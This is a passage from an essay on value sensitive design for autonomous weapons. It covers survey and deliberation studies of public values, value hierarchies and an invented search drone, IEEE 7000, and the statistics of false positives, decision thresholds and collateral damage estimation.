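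The conversation was more informative. A computer vision expert thought 99 per cent confidence was too uncertain to rely on, while military participants took the figure as a sign of greater reliability. Both valued reliability, and they might have rated it equally while wanting different weapons. The experts also named values missing from the researchers' list, including distinction, necessity and precaution. It is surprising that a list of values for weapons omitted distinction, and a questionnaire with fixed answers might never have revealed the omission.

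Deliberation can also produce the list of values. Boshuijzen-van Burken, Spruit and colleagues did this for an Australian project on military autonomy, reported in *Value Sensitive Design Meets Participatory Value Evaluation for Autonomous Systems in Defence* (2023). They interviewed seven people and then held a two-hour online session with 17, including engineers, lawyers and ethicists. Participants used the names of fruits and animals as pseudonyms so that seniority and confidence would count for less. They typed their ideas on a shared board, matched values to particular machines and suggested how engineers could build those values in.

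The group came up with 51 values, which the researchers sorted into categories such as learning, transparency, reliability, explainability, accountability and security. None of the categories is called dignity or justice. The participants worried most about trustworthiness and that an enemy might compromise the systems. They considered distinction, control and traceability important for a drone that drops bombs. They proposed that the drone alert a human before attacking and that its owners release videos for outside review.

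The researchers point out that their method influenced these results. They showed participants an example list drawn from existing literature, so some of the values unsurprisingly resemble published principles for responsible AI. They also began by asking about threats to Australia in the broadest sense. The interviews took place soon after catastrophic bushfires and floods, and all the interviewees mentioned climate change. One of the three machines the group chose to work on was a drone that plants trees.

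### Designing a weapon on a budget

The largest of these studies that made people trade values against each other started from the group session's list. It used participatory value evaluation, a method economists developed for government decisions. The Dutch government has used it for questions such as COVID-19 policy. Participants take the decision-maker's place. They see the options with their costs and effects, choose within a fixed budget and explain their choices in writing.

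*Autonomous military systems beyond human control* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, de Vries and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to military technology for the first time. Between March and May 2023, 1,980 Australians designed an armed drone and a mine-clearing submarine, with a budget that covered at most about a quarter of the options. The researchers weighted the answers to match the population by age, gender and education. The Australian government paid for the research through a defence research centre.

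Before the design tasks, participants gave their opinion of autonomous technologies that can detect and strike a target. Fifty-four per cent supported developing them and 13 per cent did not know. Another 25 per cent were opposed "unless they are better" at it than humans, and only 8 per cent were opposed even if the machines were better. Anyone who thinks that killing by machine is wrong in itself would have to give this last answer.

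In a 2019 poll for the campaigners, by contrast, 59 per cent of Australians opposed autonomous weapons and 16 per cent supported them. Russia's invasion of Ukraine came between the two surveys and may have changed some minds. The wording also differed, since the later question referred to Australia's defence and let opponents make their objection conditional.

By default, the submarine could detonate a mine by itself if its certainty of having found one was 99 per cent. Participants used sliders to spend money on human control, more sensors, more batteries or more Australian and allied parts. They increased human control least often, though about two-thirds paid for some. Thirty-one per cent left the submarine fully autonomous, 61 per cent required it to request permission when its certainty was below 99 per cent, and 7 per cent chose something stricter.

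The researchers then grouped people statistically by the similarity of their choices. The largest group, 69 per cent, spread its money fairly evenly. Another 15 per cent put most of their money into batteries, for reliability, and next to nothing into control. A further 8 per cent spent far more on control than on anything else. The remaining 9 per cent bought almost nothing, perhaps because they had trouble with the sliders or weren't taking the survey seriously.

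The armed drone hit its intended target in 98 per cent of cases by default, and participants could add any of seven features within their budget. Their choices fell into three groups. The table shows the percentage who bought each feature and, in the last row, the percentage who had said beforehand that they opposed such systems.

| Feature | Everyone | Group 1 (58% of people) | Group 2 (23%) | Group 3 (19%) |
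|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video recordings of bombings | 40 | 42 | 34 | 38 |
| Emergency communication system | 39 | 28 | 100 | 0 |
| Extra battery power | 32 | 45 | 0 | 29 |
| Human-assisted decision making | 28 | 0 | 42 | 99 |
| Geographical restriction | 26 | 30 | 16 | 23 |
| Clasp for spreading seeds | 18 | 25 | 0 | 18 |
| Swarm mode | 10 | 16 | 3 | 0 |
| *Opposed such systems beforehand* | 33 | 30 | 36 | 42 |

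Some opponents of autonomy spent their money on human control, but the published percentages imply that about half of them belonged to the group in which nobody bought human-assisted decisions for the drone. For the submarine, only about one opponent in eight was in the group that put human control first.

Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues see this as evidence that the public's views are more nuanced than the international debate. A simpler explanation is that three-quarters of the opponents had objected only as long as machines were worse than people, so they could consistently spend money on making the machine better. The 8 per cent who objected unconditionally could not express this in the design tasks, because refusing to buy features did not stop the weapon from being built.

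The written explanations suggest that many participants valued human control as a safeguard against mistakes. One wrote that autonomy was fine, and probably preferable, as long as the device was "reliable and sensitive". Participants often thought control mattered less for a submarine deep underwater than for a drone carrying bombs over populated areas. Of those who had bought no human control for the submarine, 23 per cent bought it for the drone.

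The same explanations show that inferring a value from a purchase is risky. The researchers had included video recordings to represent accountability and accuracy. Participants rarely mentioned accountability. More often, they wanted the recordings to verify that the drone had hit the right target, settle factual disputes or improve the system. Many who bought batteries wanted to get the drone back. Some chose emergency communications because bushfires had cut off their own telephones, a reason that has little to do with targeting. Without the explanations, an engineer might have recorded wide support for accountability and overlooked verifiability and retrieval.

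People's purchases also depended on prices, which the researchers set with the help of experts. A feature that costs more will attract fewer buyers even if people value it just as highly. So although 28 per cent bought human-assisted decisions, this does not mean that human control deserves 28 per cent of the weight in a design. Comparing the two tasks also does not show exactly how much more people wanted control over a lethal machine, because the submarine and drone tasks had different options and different ways of choosing.

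Even so, the budget measured trade-offs that the rating scales could not. Three-quarters of the officer trainees called the loss of human control an important risk, but they didn't have to give up batteries or sensors to avoid it. When the Australian public had to pay for control, most bought a little for the submarine and none for the drone. A team could reasonably conclude that many people will accept less direct control in exchange for proven reliability, but the law may still require control even where the public would rather spend the money elsewhere.

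### Who was not asked

Apart from the Ipsos polls, nearly all the participants in these studies were Dutch, American or Australian. This matters because many of the Australians' reasons were specific to their country. They wanted Australian-made parts, for example, because they live on a remote island continent and doubt that their allies would help. The researchers recommend repeating the study in countries that are Australia's military partners, such as NATO members. That would help allies who plan to build weapons together, but it would be a weak test of whether the ranking is universal. Verdiesen and colleagues suggest repeating their own study in cultures with different attitudes to drones and robots, which would be a more demanding test.

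Coverage was incomplete even within Australia. Ethics rules kept serving members of the armed forces out of the group session. The researchers also tried unsuccessfully to consult neurodivergent people about the survey's design, along with groups for whom the format might be a poor cultural fit, potentially including Indigenous groups.

The people most affected by an autonomous weapon are those it might kill. The Australian project used a method of choosing participants that prioritizes the people most affected, and it listed citizens of hostile nations as stakeholders, but its final survey went only to residents of Australia. In the other two studies, Dutch and American respondents judged attacks on a road in Iraq and a village in Nigeria. An American who accepts a certain error rate for that village accepts it on behalf of its residents, and researchers would have to ask Nigerians whether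 they accept it too.

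## Turning a value into norms and requirements

Values such as "accountability" and "safety" are too abstract for an engineer to build to, and would be even if surveys had settled how people rank their values. Designers can use a values hierarchy to record how they got from a value to a requirement, but each step still takes a good deal of judgement.

### Reading a hierarchy down and up

In *Design for values*, the philosopher Ibo van de Poel (2024) allows designers to subdivide each of the three levels as needed. When he first proposed the hierarchy in 2013, his example was the housing of laying hens. The top-level value is animal welfare. One norm under it is that hens should have enough living space. A requirement under that norm is a minimum area per hen, which European Union law sets at 750 square centimetres for caged hens.

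Designers have to know what a value means before they can work down the hierarchy from it. Van de Poel calls this step conceptualisation and illustrates it with privacy in a health app. If privacy means secrecy, the app should collect as little data as possible and delete it after a while. If it means control, users must be able to decide who sees which data. If it means that information should go only where people find it fitting, such as to their doctor but not to their employer, the app must have rules for each flow of data. Dignity raised the same difficulty, since each meaning of the word led to a different weapon.

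Conceptualising a value, or clarifying what it means, hardly depends on context, but specifying it as norms and requirements does. Safety means the same for a plastic ship and a steel one, but the two ships must meet different requirements to be safe. In a hierarchy with values at the top, each norm or requirement states what the item above it calls for in the case at hand, and exists for the sake of that item. A reviewer can therefore start from any feature of a finished weapon and keep asking what it is for, which can reveal values that the designers never wrote down, or a feature that serves no value.

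"For the sake of" covers several relations. *Designing for Human Rights in AI* (Aizenberg and van den Hoven, 2020) repeats van de Poel's list of four: the lower item may be a means to the higher one, be a goal that contributes to it, enable it without contributing directly, or remove an obstacle to it. A flight recorder, for example, enables an investigation, but people still have to carry it out.

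Aizenberg and van den Hoven also stress that the steps are not deductive. Privacy may call for informed consent and a right to erasure in one setting, while in another these norms may be insufficient or irrelevant. A person can therefore consistently accept a value and reject the norm beneath it. People who disagree can at least use the hierarchy to see which step they disagree about.

### What makes a specification adequate

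Neither the step from value to norm nor the step from norm to requirement follows by logic alone, so a reviewer needs some other way to tell a good specification from a bad one. Van de Poel's original account has separate criteria for each step.

A norm must be both an appropriate and a sufficient response to the value. Suppose a team derives only one norm from the value of civilian life, that the army must compensate the family of every civilian it kills. This is not an appropriate response on its own, because it treats deaths as an expense. A norm against attacking schools is appropriate but insufficient, because most civilians are not in schools.

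A requirement must be more specific than its norm about where it applies, what goal it sets or what actions it demands. For the legal duty to warn civilians before an attack, a team could specify that in towns (the scope), the weapon broadcasts a warning two minutes before it fires (the action), which nine in ten residents should be able to hear (the goal). But a weapon could meet this requirement without fulfilling the norm, for example by broadcasting the warning in a language that the residents do not speak.

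A norm can contain a number and still be too general to be a requirement. The textbook chapter *Designing for Values* gives the example of a bridge that should hold five times its expected load. The chapter places this on the middle level, with other norms, because engineers can build many different bridges that meet it. The requirements beneath it would specify the features of one bridge.

These criteria make it easier to argue about a specification but do not settle the argument, because whether a norm is sufficient is itself a value judgement. Van de Poel and his colleague Peter Kroes accepted in 2015 that this makes it impossible to measure values objectively. They advised designers to tie each specification to moral philosophy or law, to existing standards, and to experience with earlier designs.

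### A hierarchy for accountability

Ilse Verdiesen, a Dutch army major and first author of the convoy study, published one of the few values hierarchies for autonomous weapons in an essay for a student contest. She chose accountability, by which she meant justifying what the weapon did, and derived two norms from it.

The first norm is transparency of decision-making. To meet it, the weapon must display its decision tree and the variables it used, such as the expected percentage of collateral damage from each possible attack. Investigators could use these figures to judge whether the attack was proportionate. The weapon must also present its sensor data, such as images of the site, so that investigators can check whether it distinguished fighters from civilians.

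The second norm is insight into the algorithm. It requires a screen that shows the algorithm in a form people can read, and a function for downloading any changes the weapon has made to its own program by learning. Verdiesen suggests that an independent party, such as a United Nations war tribunal, could study the download.

A manufacturer could meet all these requirements without making anybody accountable. One reason is that most image-recognition software now consists of neural networks, which have no decision tree to display. The "algorithm" is largely a list of millions of numbers, and a screen could show them all legibly without helping anyone understand why the weapon fired.

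The larger reason is that accountability is a relation between people. The political scientist Mark Bovens defined it in 2007 as a relationship in which someone must explain and justify his conduct to a forum that can question and judge him, and he may face consequences. Verdiesen's hierarchy covers the data the forum would examine, but it doesn't require the army to hand the data over, a specific officer to answer questions about it, or consequences to follow if the answers are bad. In van de Poel's terms, the displays and downloads enable accountability without producing it.

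So Verdiesen's norms are appropriate but insufficient, and need additional requirements for people and institutions. Aizenberg and van den Hoven allow for this, since they count social arrangements as design requirements alongside technical ones. The added requirements could name the officer who must answer questions, the body that may ask them and the period within which the army must release the record. Verdiesen seems to have grown cautious about the method. In her later doctoral dissertation she reproduced the hierarchy but used it only for orientation and inspiration, not to derive or test requirements.

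### An invented example: the search drone

Suppose a defence ministry wants a drone that searches a bounded area for military vehicles. A commander marks out up to 20 square kilometres on a map, sets a time limit of up to an hour and selects types of vehicle from a list. The drone flies over the area, compares what its cameras detect with the selected types and fires a small missile at any vehicle that matches, without waiting for human approval. Its software stops learning once testing begins. Civilians, including farmers and delivery drivers, use the same roads as the enemy.

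The design team starts from the law of war and adds what it thinks justice and accountability require. In the table, a dagger (†) marks each norm or requirement that the team could derive from the level above only by making its own value judgement.

| Value | Norm | Design requirement | What the team had to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian life | Attack only military objectives | In tests, the drone mistakes no more than a set share of civilian vehicles for targets † | How many mistakes are tolerable |
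| Civilian life | Do not attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive | The drone aborts if it detects more than a set number of people near the vehicle † | How many people to put at risk for one vehicle |
| Civilian life | Call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful | The drone aborts on command, and also whenever it loses its radio link † | Whether to give up lawful attacks when nobody can call them off |
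| Justice | Civilians in one district should run no greater risk of mistakes than those in another † | The false positive rate in each district stays within a set margin of the average † | Whether justice means equal risk here, and how much inequality to allow |
| Justice | The army should accept some losses of its own to spare bystanders † | The drone flies low enough to identify a vehicle's type, even within range of enemy fire † | How many drones to lose for a better view |
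| Accountability | A named person answers for each attack † | The drone stays locked until a commander enters her name, the area, the time limit and the target types | Who that person should be |
| Accountability | Investigators can reconstruct each attack † | The drone transmits its images, its classification of the target and its position before it fires | How much an army owes to investigators |
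| Accountability | Victims' families can find out what happened † | The ministry gives an independent investigator the record within 60 days of a complaint † | Which military secrets should give way, and how soon |

Eleven of the sixteen steps needed a value judgement. The first three norms have no dagger because they come from the law of war, whose drafters had already made the judgement, though the team also made a judgement when it chose the law as its starting point. Two requirements under accountability have no dagger because they were mostly engineering once the team had fixed the norm. For example, the drone has to transmit its record before it fires because the enemy may shoot it down afterwards.

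A single requirement mixes facts and values. For the limit on the number of people near the vehicle, physicists can calculate how far the fragments fly, and testers can measure how reliably the cameras detect someone under a tree. But how many people it is acceptable to endanger is a value judgment that the team can't settle with these measurements.

Reading the table upwards helps when somebody proposes a change. An engineer may want to save battery power by transmitting one blurred image instead of several sharp ones. The sharp images are there to let investigators reconstruct the attack, so the proposal is acceptable only if they could still reconstruct it from the blurred one.

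### The Tactical Tomahawk interface

Missy Cummings tried value sensitive design on the Tactical Tomahawk, a cruise missile that an officer can redirect to a different target in flight with a few clicks of a mouse. Earlier versions needed long advance planning and flew to the target planners had chosen before launch.

Cummings used the interface for these decisions as a case study for engineering teachers, who struggled to fit ethics into technical courses. With human welfare as the top value, the technical question was how much of the retargeting the computer should do.

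In *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, Cummings (2006) considered this a moral question because people tend to accept a computer's recommendation without looking for evidence against it. They may also feel less responsible for the result, so that the interface becomes what she calls a "moral buffer" between them and the people they kill. Her example of a bad choice is a military mission-planning program whose help feature was a cheerful cartoon dog, which she thought could add to users' detachment from the deaths they were planning.

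Cummings's remedies are specific enough to use as design requirements. She recommends keeping operators involved in the decision even if this makes them slower, and involving as few people as possible, because responsibility is diluted in a group. She also cites a flight simulator experiment in which participants who had to justify their strategies and results relied less blindly on the automation and performed better. This supports the accountability branch of a value hierarchy, because it suggests that making people answer for their decisions also improves those decisions.

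Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain published an experiment with a simulated missile-control interface in 2007. They had 42 US Navy personnel each monitor 8, 12 or 16 missiles and redirect them to urgent targets while doing other tasks. Those who controlled 16 missiles did significantly worse on three measures of performance and were less aware of the situation. A designer could turn this result into a requirement that no operator control more than 12 missiles.

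That requirement serves human welfare only if better operator performance also means fewer wrongful deaths. This is plausible, but a simulation of retargeting could not show it. The case also does not show what value sensitive design added, because human factors specialists would have tested the operators' workload anyway. Engineers at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory used ordinary user-centred design, which starts from the operators' needs, to break down the functions of the Navy's Tomahawk control system into the tasks that users perform. Value sensitive design should contribute by representing the people near the target, which a test on naval personnel alone could not do.

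When Boshuijzen-van Burken reviewed the literature in 2023, she found few reports of anyone carrying the method through its conceptual, empirical and technical stages, and none for an autonomous system. She suspected that such reports are rare because practitioners who do this work seldom publish it and academics seldom build systems.

### IEEE 7000

Engineers who want a more formal procedure can use IEEE 7000, a standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. Its international edition, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022), sets out five processes, which the search drone can illustrate.

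1. **Concept of operations and context:** the team describes how and where the ministry would use the drone and whom it would affect.
2. **Eliciting and prioritising values:** the team works with stakeholders to identify the values at stake and rank them, using ethical theories as an aid.
3. **Defining ethical requirements:** the team turns the ranked values into requirements, as in the table above.
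4. **Risk-based design:** the team looks for ways in which the design could harm those values and changes it to reduce the risk.
5. **Transparency management:** the team records its decisions and shares information with stakeholders throughout the project.

The standard's main strength for this purpose is traceability. It requires a record that connects each ethical requirement to a value, so a reviewer can follow the hierarchy from values to requirements and back. It also requires the team to consider values relevant to the culture where people will use the system, which for a weapon ought to include the culture of the people it flies over.

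Other features of the standard suit weapons less well. The introduction gives the aim as making products that enable the values of an organisation and its customers, and a weapon manufacturer's customer is a defence ministry. The introduction also recommends an open project culture and a wide group of stakeholders, which secrecy makes difficult. According to its catalogue entry (ISO/IEC/IEEE, 2022), the standard gives no specific guidance on designing algorithms to apply values such as fairness, so a team that follows it still has to choose its own limit on mistakes.

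IEEE (2021) lists the standard as active and shows no current projects for the group that wrote it. IEEE approved the standard in June 2021 and published it that September, and the two main international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, adopted it in November 2022. Its next review is due within ten years of publication. Use is voluntary, and IEEE warns that complying with a standard does not amount to complying with the law. A certificate of conformity would be useful evidence that a manufacturer had followed a careful process, but the resulting weapon could still be bad.

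### Law as a stand-in for ethics

A team could avoid much of this work by using the law as its ethical standard. In *The Future of War*, Umbrello, Torres and De Bellis (2019) call an autonomous weapon "ethical" if it follows the laws of war and the rules of engagement, which are a force's orders about when it may fire. They argue that once the technology is good enough, such weapons should replace human soldiers and all other autonomous weapons in war.

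The shortcut has real advantages. Governments have already accepted the law of war, and a reviewer knows which rules to hold the weapon to.

Boshuijzen-van Burken agrees that the law is a necessary minimum and that programming it into a weapon is a first step. But she objects that the definition makes a weapon sound morally neutral until somebody loads the rules into it, even though Umbrello and colleagues reject the idea that technology is neutral. She also thinks they underestimate how hard it is to turn law into software. Engineers have to choose the number and kind of sensors, the thresholds, the weight of each type of data and the battery size. These choices all affect who dies, and the law does not specify any of them.

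Her first objection is a little harsh. The definition comes from a footnote in which Umbrello and colleagues call it pragmatic and describe compliance as an initial step. People can call law-abiding weapons "ethical" without believing that all other weapons are neutral.

Her second objection is much stronger, as the search drone shows. The team took all three norms on civilian life from the law, but each requirement beneath them still needed a value judgement. Two manufacturers could set different limits on mistakes, both defend them as lawful, and sell drones that kill very different numbers of farmers. Umbrello and colleagues even quote Heyns's remark that proportionality depends largely on "subjective estimates of value". If so, a programmer cannot simply copy the rule into the weapon, because someone has to make those estimates.

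Rules of engagement are a worse stand-in for ethics than the law is. Each government writes its own, so a weapon that follows them is partly doing what its owner wants. Governments usually keep much of these rules secret. The rules are often stricter than the law, but a government can relax them when a war goes badly.

The law also omits things that people value. For example, it lets soldiers kill retreating enemies who have not surrendered. Aizenberg and van den Hoven point out that designing for values can lead to requirements that go beyond the law. One such requirement in the search drone's table is to give an investigator the record of every attack that a family complains about. A team is right to take its norms from the law where the law has them, but it still has to justify the requirements itself.

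### How the translation goes wrong

A requirement can fail to capture the meaning of its norm even when everyone acts in good faith. Aizenberg and van den Hoven borrow the term "formalism trap" from Andrew Selbst and colleagues for attempts to capture a social concept such as fairness in a formula. Fairness also depends on procedure, context and whether people can contest a decision. The search drone could make mistakes at the same rate in every district and still treat one unfairly if only its residents had nowhere to complain.

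The drone's limit on people near the vehicle has a similar fault. It is easy to test because it leaves out the value of the particular target, which proportionality requires attackers to weigh against the expected harm. A fixed limit of two people is the same whether the target is a broken-down army truck or a rocket launcher about to fire on a city.

Teams are also tempted to choose requirements because they can measure them. American commanders in Vietnam had no front line by which to judge their progress, so they counted enemy dead. This gave units an incentive to kill and to report dead civilians as enemy fighters, and commanders could learn little from the count about whether they were winning. The search drone's designers could make a similar mistake by requiring a certain accuracy on a library of photographs, which they can measure cheaply and precisely. Testing whether the drone holds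 its fire when a crew climbs out with raised hands would take expensive trials with actors and dummies. If money runs short, the team will probably cut those trials and keep the accuracy requirement.

Sometimes a value is never translated into requirements. Verdiesen identified four values in a scenario about a drone guarding a convoy: security, accountability, responsibility and human life. She worked out requirements only for accountability. That was reasonable in a short essay meant to illustrate a method, but a manufacturer that did the same could present a detailed hierarchy with no requirements about killing.

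The search drone's table has a gap of this kind because it omits dignity. The drone's targets have crews, so the strict reading of inherent worth would rule it out. If the team leaves dignity out of the table, the drone can pass every check without anyone defending the omission. It would be more honest to list dignity at the top, leave the space beneath it empty, and record who decided to go ahead anyway and why.

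## Setting numerical limits for distinction and proportionality

The search drone's requirements left two numbers blank: for distinction, the share of civilian vehicles it may mistake for targets, and for proportionality, the number of people who may be near a vehicle when the drone fires. The design team needs both before it can finish the software.

### Why 98 per cent accuracy can mean mostly wrong

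Suppose 1,000 vehicles pass through the search area and 10 of them are military. The drone recognises 98 per cent of military vehicles and mistakes 2 per cent of civilian vehicles for military ones (its false positive rate). It would class about 10 military and 20 civilian vehicles as targets, so about two in three of its targets would be civilian, even though its manufacturer could truthfully call it 98 per cent accurate.

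The errors add up because there are so many more civilian vehicles to make errors about. The same drone does better where military vehicles are more common:

| Military vehicles per 1,000 | Military vehicles classed as targets | Civilian vehicles classed as targets | Share of targets that are civilian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.8 | 19.8 | 67% |
| 50 | 49 | 19 | 28% |
| 500 | 490 | 10 | 2% |

Statisticians call the military share of the traffic the base rate. An accuracy figure can be worthless without it. If 10 of every 1,000 vehicles are military, a program that classed every vehicle as civilian would be 99 per cent accurate but would never find a target.

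The team can work backwards from the result it wants. Let *p* be the base rate, *s* the share of military vehicles that the drone recognises and *f* the false positive rate. The share of its targets that really are military is then

*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

If the team wants this share to be 99 per cent when *p* is 1 per cent and *s* is 98 per cent, then

*f* = (0.01 × 0.98 × 0.01) / (0.99 × 0.99) ≈ 0.0001.

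That is 1 in 10,000, two hundred times stricter than 2 per cent, and testers would still have to prove that the drone achieves it.

The limit must also specify whether it applies per image or per vehicle, because a drone may photograph the same van many times. If the drone fires after any single match, and its errors on different images are independent, an error rate of 1 in 10,000 per image gives the van about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being attacked over ten images. Requiring several images to match would lower the risk, though probably by less than if the errors were independent, because a van that resembles a rocket launcher in one image is likely to resemble one in the next.

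The team also cannot rely on the confidence score that the software attaches to each vehicle, because the score depends on the mix of images in the training data. Suppose half of those images showed military vehicles, and a score of 99 per cent was correct for that mix. On a road where one vehicle in a hundred is military, the same evidence would mean only a 50 per cent probability that the vehicle is military. The computer vision expert in the value deliberation study therefore had reason to distrust a figure of 99 per cent.

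A commander can change the base rate by choosing where and when to use the drone, and closing a road to civilians may protect them more than years of work on the software. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), armies already typically use autonomous weapons only against objects such as missiles, radars and warships, and mostly where no civilians are present. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, a 2025 article that takes the opposite side from the ICRC, argues that critics ignore how armies actually develop and deploy these weapons. Because base rates differ, a mediocre classifier may be acceptable at sea and a very good one unacceptable in a town. This is a reason to restrict where armies use the technology, and also a reason not to condemn it as such.

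But the base rate is partly a guess about the enemy. If the commander expects 50 military vehicles and the enemy has withdrawn overnight, the drone will still classify about 20 vehicles as targets, and all of them will be civilian.

### Who bears the risk of error

Engineers can usually lower the false positive rate by raising the score a vehicle needs before the drone treats it as a target, but the drone then misses more military vehicles. Suppose the stricter setting lowers the false positive rate to 1 in 10,000 but recognises only six of the ten military vehicles. One of the other four may be a rocket launcher that later shells a town. The stricter setting therefore shifts risk from civilians on the road to the people whom the launcher might hit. Better sensors can reduce the risk to both groups, but someone still has to decide how to divide the remaining risk between them.

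This division changes if a person can also veto the shot. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021) sets out the possible combinations of human and machine error. If the operator and the machine must both classify a target as unprotected, they attack a protected person only when both are wrong. But a lawful target escapes if either wrongly classifies it as protected. The search drone fires without human review, so its own threshold has to prevent nearly all the mistakes.

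The value judgement in a threshold can be expressed as a number, *k*. If wrongly attacking a civilian vehicle is *k* times as bad as letting a military one go, the drone should fire only when the probability that the vehicle is military exceeds *k*/(*k* + 1). A threshold of 90 per cent corresponds to a *k* of 9, and 99 per cent to a *k* of 99. The team cannot determine by experiment what *k* should be. Doctors can tolerate many false alarms in cancer screening because a second test follows, which is not possible with a missile strike.

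Any threshold short of certainty implies some ratio between the harm of killing a family and the harm of missing a truck, whether or not the team writes it down. Some people will understandably object to comparing the two at all.

The law does not specify a numerical threshold for how certain an attacker must be that a target is legitimate. The ICRC's *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support* (2024) explains that rules of engagement require "positive identification", which means reasonable certainty that a target is legitimate. Two lawyers acting in good faith could translate that standard into quite different percentages.

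### What an error rate leaves out

Testing the drone's classifier measures how often it identifies the right type of vehicle. If the crew of an army truck climb out with their hands raised, "army truck" still counts as a correct answer. The same is true of a truck full of wounded soldiers. The team therefore needs separate requirements for surrendering and wounded soldiers.

Testers also need a correct answer to compare the software's answer with, and there may not be one for civilians who take part in fighting. These civilians lose their protection from attack only while they participate directly, and lawyers disagree about what counts as direct. *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (2026) gives the example of a civilian who deploys an autonomous cyber system against a defined military target. The usual legal framework would by default class this as indirect participation,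 like scientific research and weapons production, although the civilian has set up a specific attack. If testers label such people as targets, the error rate they measure will depend on a contested reading of the law.

A limit on error rates also doesn't address doubt. Additional Protocol I requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian if they are in doubt about his status. *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021) distinguishes whether a soldier's belief about someone is true from whether it is justified. A soldier may have good evidence that a person is a civilian and still not believe it, for instance because he fears the enemy planted it. An error rate measures only how often a system's answers are true. A classifier that had learned to recognise tanks by the mud around them would score well on a muddy test range, but commanders should not accept the presence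 of mud as grounds for an attack.

The ICRC concludes that the legal definitions of a combatant and a military objective "resist being entirely reduced to a quantitative formula". It would limit autonomous weapons to targets whose legal status is unlikely to change between activation and strike. This would exclude people, and most objects that become targets only through their use, such as a farmer's lorry carrying shells.

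Even the search drone's list of military vehicles might be too general. Attackers must be able to direct a weapon at a "specific military objective", and SIPRI (2023), a peace research institute in Stockholm, reports that lawyers disagree about how specific a preprogrammed description has to be. Some think a class of targets is enough, which might allow "any rocket launcher in these 20 square kilometres", while others think the description must be narrower.

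### Weighing lives against military advantage

Proportionality is hard to quantify even before anyone sets a limit, because expected civilian deaths and military advantage have no common unit. Deaths can at least be counted, but military advantage depends on the situation, so designers cannot give each type of target a fixed score. A bridge may be very valuable while an enemy brigade is approaching it and worth nothing once the brigade has crossed. If there are two bridges, destroying one may achieve little unless the army also destroys the other.

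Just Security's *Avoiding Collateral Damage on the Battlefield* calls the comparison of civilian harm with military advantage "highly subjective" and says the duty to take precautions protects civilians better in practice. Courts use the "reasonable commander" standard. According to the international law blog Völkerrechtsblog, they ask whether a reasonable person with the information available at the time would have expected excessive harm. This leaves commanders much discretion.

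The comparison is meaningful even without a common unit. People compare unlike things all the time, and lawyers agree about extreme cases. An exchange rate inferred from a commander's past decisions would show only how that commander weighs lives, including any prejudice about whose lives matter. Reasonable commanders differ in the cases between the extremes, so a programmer who copied one of them would be choosing whose judgement to follow.

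### What armies already calculate

Armed forces have numerical methods for estimating harm to civilians. The American method, set out in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), begins with a radius around the target within which the weapon could cause unacceptable harm. The radius allows for the effects of the warhead and for errors in where the weapon lands and in the target's estimated position. Analysts combine the two errors by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. If nine in ten weapons land within 6 metres of the aimpoint, and the target has a nine in ten chance of being within 8 metres of its estimated position, the total error is √(6² + 8²) = 10 metres.

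If no civilian building or other protected object lies within the radius, the estimate is "low" and the analysts stop. Otherwise they move to the next of five levels, where they consider other weapons, fuses or angles of attack that would shrink the radius. At the first three levels, analysts aim to keep the probability of a serious wound below 10 per cent for someone standing unprotected on open ground in a summer uniform. The fourth level sets a limit on damage to buildings. Analysts estimate casualties only at the fifth level, partly from tables of population density.

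The method models blast and fragments carefully, but the choice of 10 per cent rather than 5 as the acceptable probability cannot be derived from physics. Analysts also leave out weapon malfunctions, secondary explosions, and unpredictable passers-by, including people in passing cars. Harm to people in those cars is one of the main dangers of the search drone, because it attacks vehicles on roads that civilians use.

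The analysts also assume that the target has been correctly identified, since that is mainly someone else's job. They could correctly give a "low" estimate for all 30 vehicles the drone classed as targets in the first example, even though 20 were civilian.

No step of the method measures military advantage. *The U.S. Practice of Collateral Damage Estimation and Mitigation* emphasises that American forces complete these steps before they weigh harm against advantage. CICDE (2014), the French armed forces' doctrine centre, likewise describes its method as a decision-support tool, whose result helps a commander weigh the two.

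It is also unclear how accurate the estimates are. The trade publication Defense Daily reports a call to check whether they are systematically too high or too low and to recalibrate them if so. The Pentagon says it regularly updates the method with data from strikes but does not need statistics on how effective its estimation software is in operations.

### Limits set before the attack

For years the US military used a "non-combatant casualty cut-off value", the number of expected civilian deaths above which a strike needed approval from someone more senior. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, it was 30. The Pentagon removed the value from its doctrine in 2018. Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, sees such values as part of a wider trend towards treating legal judgements as calculations, and fears that the speed and scale of AI tools that recommend targets will strengthen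 this trend.

A cut-off value determines who decides whether to approve a strike, so a strike below it can still be disproportionate. But an officer under pressure can easily mistake the value for the number of civilians a strike is allowed to kill. In 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine reported that Israeli officers had permission to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior Hamas operative. The Israeli army replied that it assesses the expected harm and advantage of every strike individually.

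With an autonomous weapon, nobody makes that individual assessment after activation. In the ICRC's view, a commander must therefore ensure beforehand that every possible strike would be lawful throughout the area and period of use. A single limit would have to be low enough for the least valuable target on the list, so the commander might give each type of target its own limit. Even separate limits could become outdated, since a rocket launcher matters less once it has run out of rockets.

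She also has to decide what the limit applies to. Under a limit of two deaths per strike, a drone with four missiles could kill eight civilians on one flight. A limit on expected deaths can also allow a strike that might kill many people. If there is a 90 per cent chance that nobody is near the target and a 10 per cent chance that a family of five is, the expected number of deaths is at most 0.5. A limit of one expected death would allow the strike, but a limit of one death in the worst plausible outcome would forbid it.

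A commander can set the limit on expected civilian harm so low that no reasonable person would call any permitted strike excessive, but this rules out some lawful attacks. A higher limit would be safe only if she could predict each target's military value at the time the drone found it.

### Arkin's ethical governor

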